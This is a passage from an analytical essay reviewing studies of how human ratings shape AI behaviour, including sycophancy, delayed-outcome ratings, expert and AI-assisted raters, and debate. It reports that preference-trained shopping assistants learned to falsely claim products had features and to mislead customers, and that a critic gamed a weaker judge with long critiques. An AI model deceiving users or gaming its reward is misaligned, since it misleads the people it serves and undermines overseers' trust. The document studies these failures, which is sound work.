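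There is some evidence that warmth can partly make up for disagreement. Cheng and colleagues had their AI write verdicts on imagined disputes, some in the style of a close friend and others in a more machine-like style. Participants were more willing to use the sycophantic AI again than the non-sycophantic one, but by a smaller margin when the verdicts were friendly. This difference between the styles was barely statistically significant. If the result holds up, an AI could keep some of its appeal by correcting people kindly, as we would expect from the prestige market.

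But the market explains why a demonstrator would be agreeable, not why a learner would find agreement attractive. This explanation depends on people already liking pleasant company, and if they do, we can explain the thumbs-up without prestige. Prestige would add something if people valued agreement more when it came from a source others respect. That is plausible, since praise from an admired teacher usually means more than praise from a stranger, but none of these experiments varied how much other people respected the AI.

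## What happens when raters can see whether an answer worked

If raters favour authoritative answers because they can't tell which answers are right, they should do so less once they can see which ones worked. Similarly, players in the online quiz consulted the record of whom others had copied mainly when they couldn't ask for scores. Developers can change what raters see by asking for ratings later or by helping raters check answers. For some tasks, they can replace the rating with an automated test.

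### Rating advice before acting on it

When a customer rates a shop assistant at the till, her rating partly reflects her hopes for what she has just bought. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied AI shopping assistants trained with ratings of this kind as the reward. The assistant had a sometimes incomplete list of product features, while the customer could see only prices, so a customer who wanted an 8K television had to rely on the assistant to tell her which ones were 8K.

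When the list showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, one of the assistants claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before preference training and 67.9% of the time after. When the list didn't include that information, unfounded claims that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, even as the share of responses with the top rating rose to over 80% (a 48% increase, according to the paper).

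| Kind of language | What it means | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | 57.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% |
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | 39.8% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers, or appeals to unnamed experts | 26.8% |

The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. To measure indifference, the researchers compared what an assistant told customers with the probability it assigned to the same statement in a multiple-choice question. Training weakened the link between the two, mainly by making the assistant's claims depend less on its knowledge of the products rather than by making that knowledge worse.

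The ratings used in training came from an AI, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The assistants came from an earlier experiment, reported in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama simulated customers who talked to two assistants, decided what to buy and said which service they preferred. The main text of *Machine Bullshit* doesn't specify who or what gave the satisfaction ratings behind the 80% figure. An OpenAI model, o3-mini, identified the misleading language. Its labels matched the human annotators' majority view 70–90% of the time, although the annotators hardly agreed with one another.

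The study therefore shows what training on simulated customers can do, but it doesn't show what people reward. The simulated customers didn't see anybody else trusting the assistant, so strict prestige bias can't explain the result. Lack of information can explain it, because a customer who can't check a claim has little reason to mark it down.

### Asking again when the results are in

Suppose 40% of the televisions that customers ask about have the right screen. Customers give the assistant 5 out of 5 when it says a television has the screen and 3 when it says the television doesn't. An honest assistant then averages 3.8, and one that always says yes averages 5. If customers instead rate after delivery, and give 1 to an assistant that misled them, the honest assistant still averages 3.8, but the one that always says yes averages 2.6.

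In the RLHS experiment, Liang and colleagues also trained assistants on ratings of this second kind. The simulated customer rated the service only after it had made its decision and the software had shown it whether the product met its requirement. The outcome is also simulated, so nobody has to buy anything. Even an inaccurate outcome can be useful if it doesn't depend on what the assistant said, because the assistant then can't earn a better rating by raising the customer's hopes.

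The researchers tested the two kinds of assistant on 200 people, each of whom shopped with one of them and rated it twice.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

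A value of 1 means the customer got the required feature at the lowest available price, 0 means they bought nothing, and −1 means the product lacked the feature. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they learned the outcome, and more than a point apart afterwards. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious faults, but the gap is partly due to the study's design, because the second screen revealed the fact that one assistant tended to misstate.

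Most outcomes are less clear. Suppose the wrong advice about ibuprofen and lisinopril caused noticeable trouble for one user in 50. The other 49 would report that it worked, so even ratings collected a month later would barely distinguish it from the right advice. Hill and Kintigh found the same problem among Ache hunters, whose skill can be judged only over a great many hunts.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested delayed ratings in ordinary use, with a browser extension that asked eight people to rate their chatbot conversations and asked again when they read an email on a similar topic. Of 182 conversations, 71 got a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 and fell in 32, while accuracy ratings changed in 23 and fell in 20. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy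 that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. With eight participants, the results are only suggestive, and the repeated questions may have made people more critical, as one participant reported.

Much larger data come from Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had an AI classify over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. But when users had acted on its advice and regretted it, for instance after sending a message Claude had drafted, the share of thumbs-up was well below average.

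These ratings seem to depend on whether users had noticed that something went wrong. But the comparison is partly circular, because the classifier often identified the unhappy users by their expressions of regret. It also can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

### Expert raters and AI help

Knowing the subject should also make it easier to see whether an answer is good. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who didn't know where answers came from found inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) found no significant evidence that participants thought answers rated perfect by experts were easier to act on, although only 22 answers got that rating.

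Experts also miss many errors. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts flagged 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing an error (21% of the time) than after seeing a correct assessment (17%).

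Experts can also share lay people's tastes. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated AI answers above answers written by therapists. These ratings may have been sound, because participants were rating qualities such as clarity and respect, which an AI answer can have. None of these studies compares the share of errors that experts and lay people miss in the same answers, so they don't show how much a developer would gain by hiring experts.

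Another option is to give ordinary raters an AI assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in AI answers with nine different kinds of help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. They used two kinds of help. One listed up to three possible answers with reasons, and the other divided the task into steps and suggested answers to the steps where the AI's confidence was high.

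*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate, in which two copies of an AI defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The questions covered little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

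| Study and task | Kind of help | Errors without help | Errors with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, difficult facts | Search results and quotations | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, all tasks | Possible answers with reasons | 37.5% | 38.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, all tasks | Division into steps | 37.5% | 35.5% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | One AI adviser | 48.8% | 51.3% |
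| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | Debate between two AIs | 58.7% | 42.4% |

In the last two rows, "without help" refers to the same people's answers before they got help. Debate had the largest effect, but the debate group also started with the most errors. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 questioned a single adviser. With groups of this size, chance could easily explain the difference between their final error rates (42.4% and 51.3%).

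Other results on debate are mixed. In Jain and colleagues' study, a one-round debate did not significantly change accuracy. Carro and colleagues tested some AI judges without first giving them a false belief. Among these judges, debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Combining several votes helped people further. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, errors fell from 54.2% before the debate to 34.7% after it.

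AI assistance can also work well on tasks other than the usual laboratory puzzles. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. The assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24–34%.

### How help turns into persuasion

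Raters can't fully check an AI assistant's verdict either. Jain and colleagues studied 280 sentences for which their AI had low confidence in its verdict. When the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than those without help, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Search results and quotations from websites helped less when the AI was right (79.3%), but did no harm when it was wrong.

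Some raters also saw the AI's confidence, which was never above 62% on these sentences. Yet they too relied on its wrong verdicts, which deference to a confident source can't easily explain. An argument with evidence attached may be persuasive even when raters can see that the AI is unsure.

A small change in overall accuracy can hide a large loss. With a list of possible answers, the raters in Shi and colleagues' study did 7.3 percentage points better on questions that the AI got right by itself. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, a loss of 16.1 points. The AI was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the overall change was

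0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

On average the raters were almost as accurate as before, but they corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, and correcting mistakes is the main reason to have raters. The researchers call these comparisons observational, so differences other than the help may have contributed to the results.

Raters saw the list in random order, without the AI's ranking or confidence. When the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% on a set about values. They can't have been deferring to the AI's ranking, because they didn't see it. The AI probably ranked highest the answers that people also find more plausible.

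Training can make a helper more persuasive without making it more useful. In another Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to solve maths problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. The critic was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques.

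A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also left the critic less room to explain a real error. With the limit, debate worked fairly well. The AI's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising.

Help may also stop being useful as raters improve. Over successive rounds of Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

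### When a computer can check the answer

Kenton and colleagues also trained the AI without a judge, using a program that compared its final answer with the known one. Accuracy then peaked at 77.3%. Because such a program checks only the final answer, tone, length and reputation don't affect the reward. But an AI that reaches the right number through mistaken reasoning still gets the full reward.

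A faulty program can pass its tests by luck. If it fails on 5% of possible inputs and the developer picks test inputs at random, it has about a 90% chance of passing two tests and about a 17% chance of passing 34, the average number for the problems that Wen and colleagues used. More tests therefore help a lot, provided they test the right thing.

Raters who can test an answer may still not see whether it worked. A developer who wants a program to sort a list of names might test only whether the output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass every such test.

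A proof checker is stricter than a set of tests. It verifies every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, so it can establish that a claim holds for all inputs, not only the tested ones. But it verifies the claim only as written. If the claim is that a program's output is in alphabetical order, a useless program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. To rule out that program, the developer must also require the output to contain the same names as the input. Somebody must still judge whether the formal claim captures what the developer wants, and that judgement can be as hasty as any rating.

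Outsiders can't easily tell how much leading companies still rely on human ratings for questions that no program can check, such as how to settle a quarrel. In 2025, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of its training. Kenton and colleagues think feedback from AI judges could become the dominant method for tasks without known answers.

The most concrete evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who tested a reward model as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5. They designed 360 prompts to encourage an AI to take over a user's judgement, and generated up to 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the reward model scored highest did not much change how common this behaviour was. Researchers were evidently still using reward models of this kind in early 2026, and this one did not simply reproduce the preferences in users' thumbs-up ratings. But the test doesn't show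 how much of Claude's training depended on this reward model.

### Why better evidence doesn't favour the prestige account

Most of these findings fit the prediction that people rely less on indirect cues when they can see outcomes, but any sensible person would do that, and the rival explanations also allow for it. A halo effect or a preference for easy reading might persist, but raters would also have much stronger information to go on. If the problem is that ratings are a faulty measure, ratings made after the outcome is known are less faulty.

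So developers have a good reason to collect better evidence whichever explanation is right, as long as they check that the evidence doesn't become a new way to persuade raters. These studies give very little support to the prestige theory. To support it, an experiment would have to find that other people's deference still sways raters after they have seen how often a source is right, and none of these studies varied both deference and evidence of success.

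### Separating source, deference and success

An experiment could independently vary the source, other people's deference and evidence of success. Participants would have two minutes to judge whether an answer to a medical question was right. Each answer would be worded the same for everyone, and only the description of the adviser who supposedly gave it would change.

| What changes | One version | The other version |
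|---|---|---|
| Source | A member of the public | A specialist doctor |
| Deference | 4 of 40 earlier participants chose to consult this adviser | 30 of 40 did |
| Evidence of success | No record shown | Right on 18 of the last 20 questions |

All eight combinations would appear equally often. The deference line has to count people who chose to consult the adviser, because counting people who agreed with the answer would test conformity instead. The experimenters should also analyse right and wrong answers separately, since an overall average could hide the effects on each. When Bajaj and Tiganj attributed other people's answers to experts, their AI judges followed both right and wrong answers more often.

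A sensible participant should pay some attention to an adviser's large following, but much less once the adviser's record is visible. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time), and good advisers are twice as likely as poor ones to attract 30 of 40 people. Without a record, a following that large raises the chance that the adviser's next answer is right from 75% to 80%. A record of 18 right answers out of 20 raises that chance to 89.7% on its own, and the following then adds less than 0.2 percentage points. If participants who know these odds still approve noticeably more wrong answers from a popular adviser with a visible record, they are giving popularity too much weight.

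| Explanation | Effect of a large following without a record | Effect with a record |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic prestige bias | More approval | Still noticeably more approval |
| Sensible use of evidence | Somewhat more approval | Almost none |
| Confidence heuristic or ease of reading | None, since the wording is the same | None |
| Halo effect | More approval, and higher ratings for friendliness | May persist, including for friendliness |

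Half of the participants should also learn that the earlier group chose advisers by number, knowing nothing else about them. Popularity gained this way is uninformative, as it was in the control groups of the quiz, so any effect it has can't come from sensible use of evidence.

The experiment would have to be large because it compares two differences. Suppose a following raises approval of wrong answers by ten percentage points without a record but has no effect with one. If each person judges one wrong answer, the experimenters would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting this, and twice as many to detect it separately among those who know that the following is worthless.
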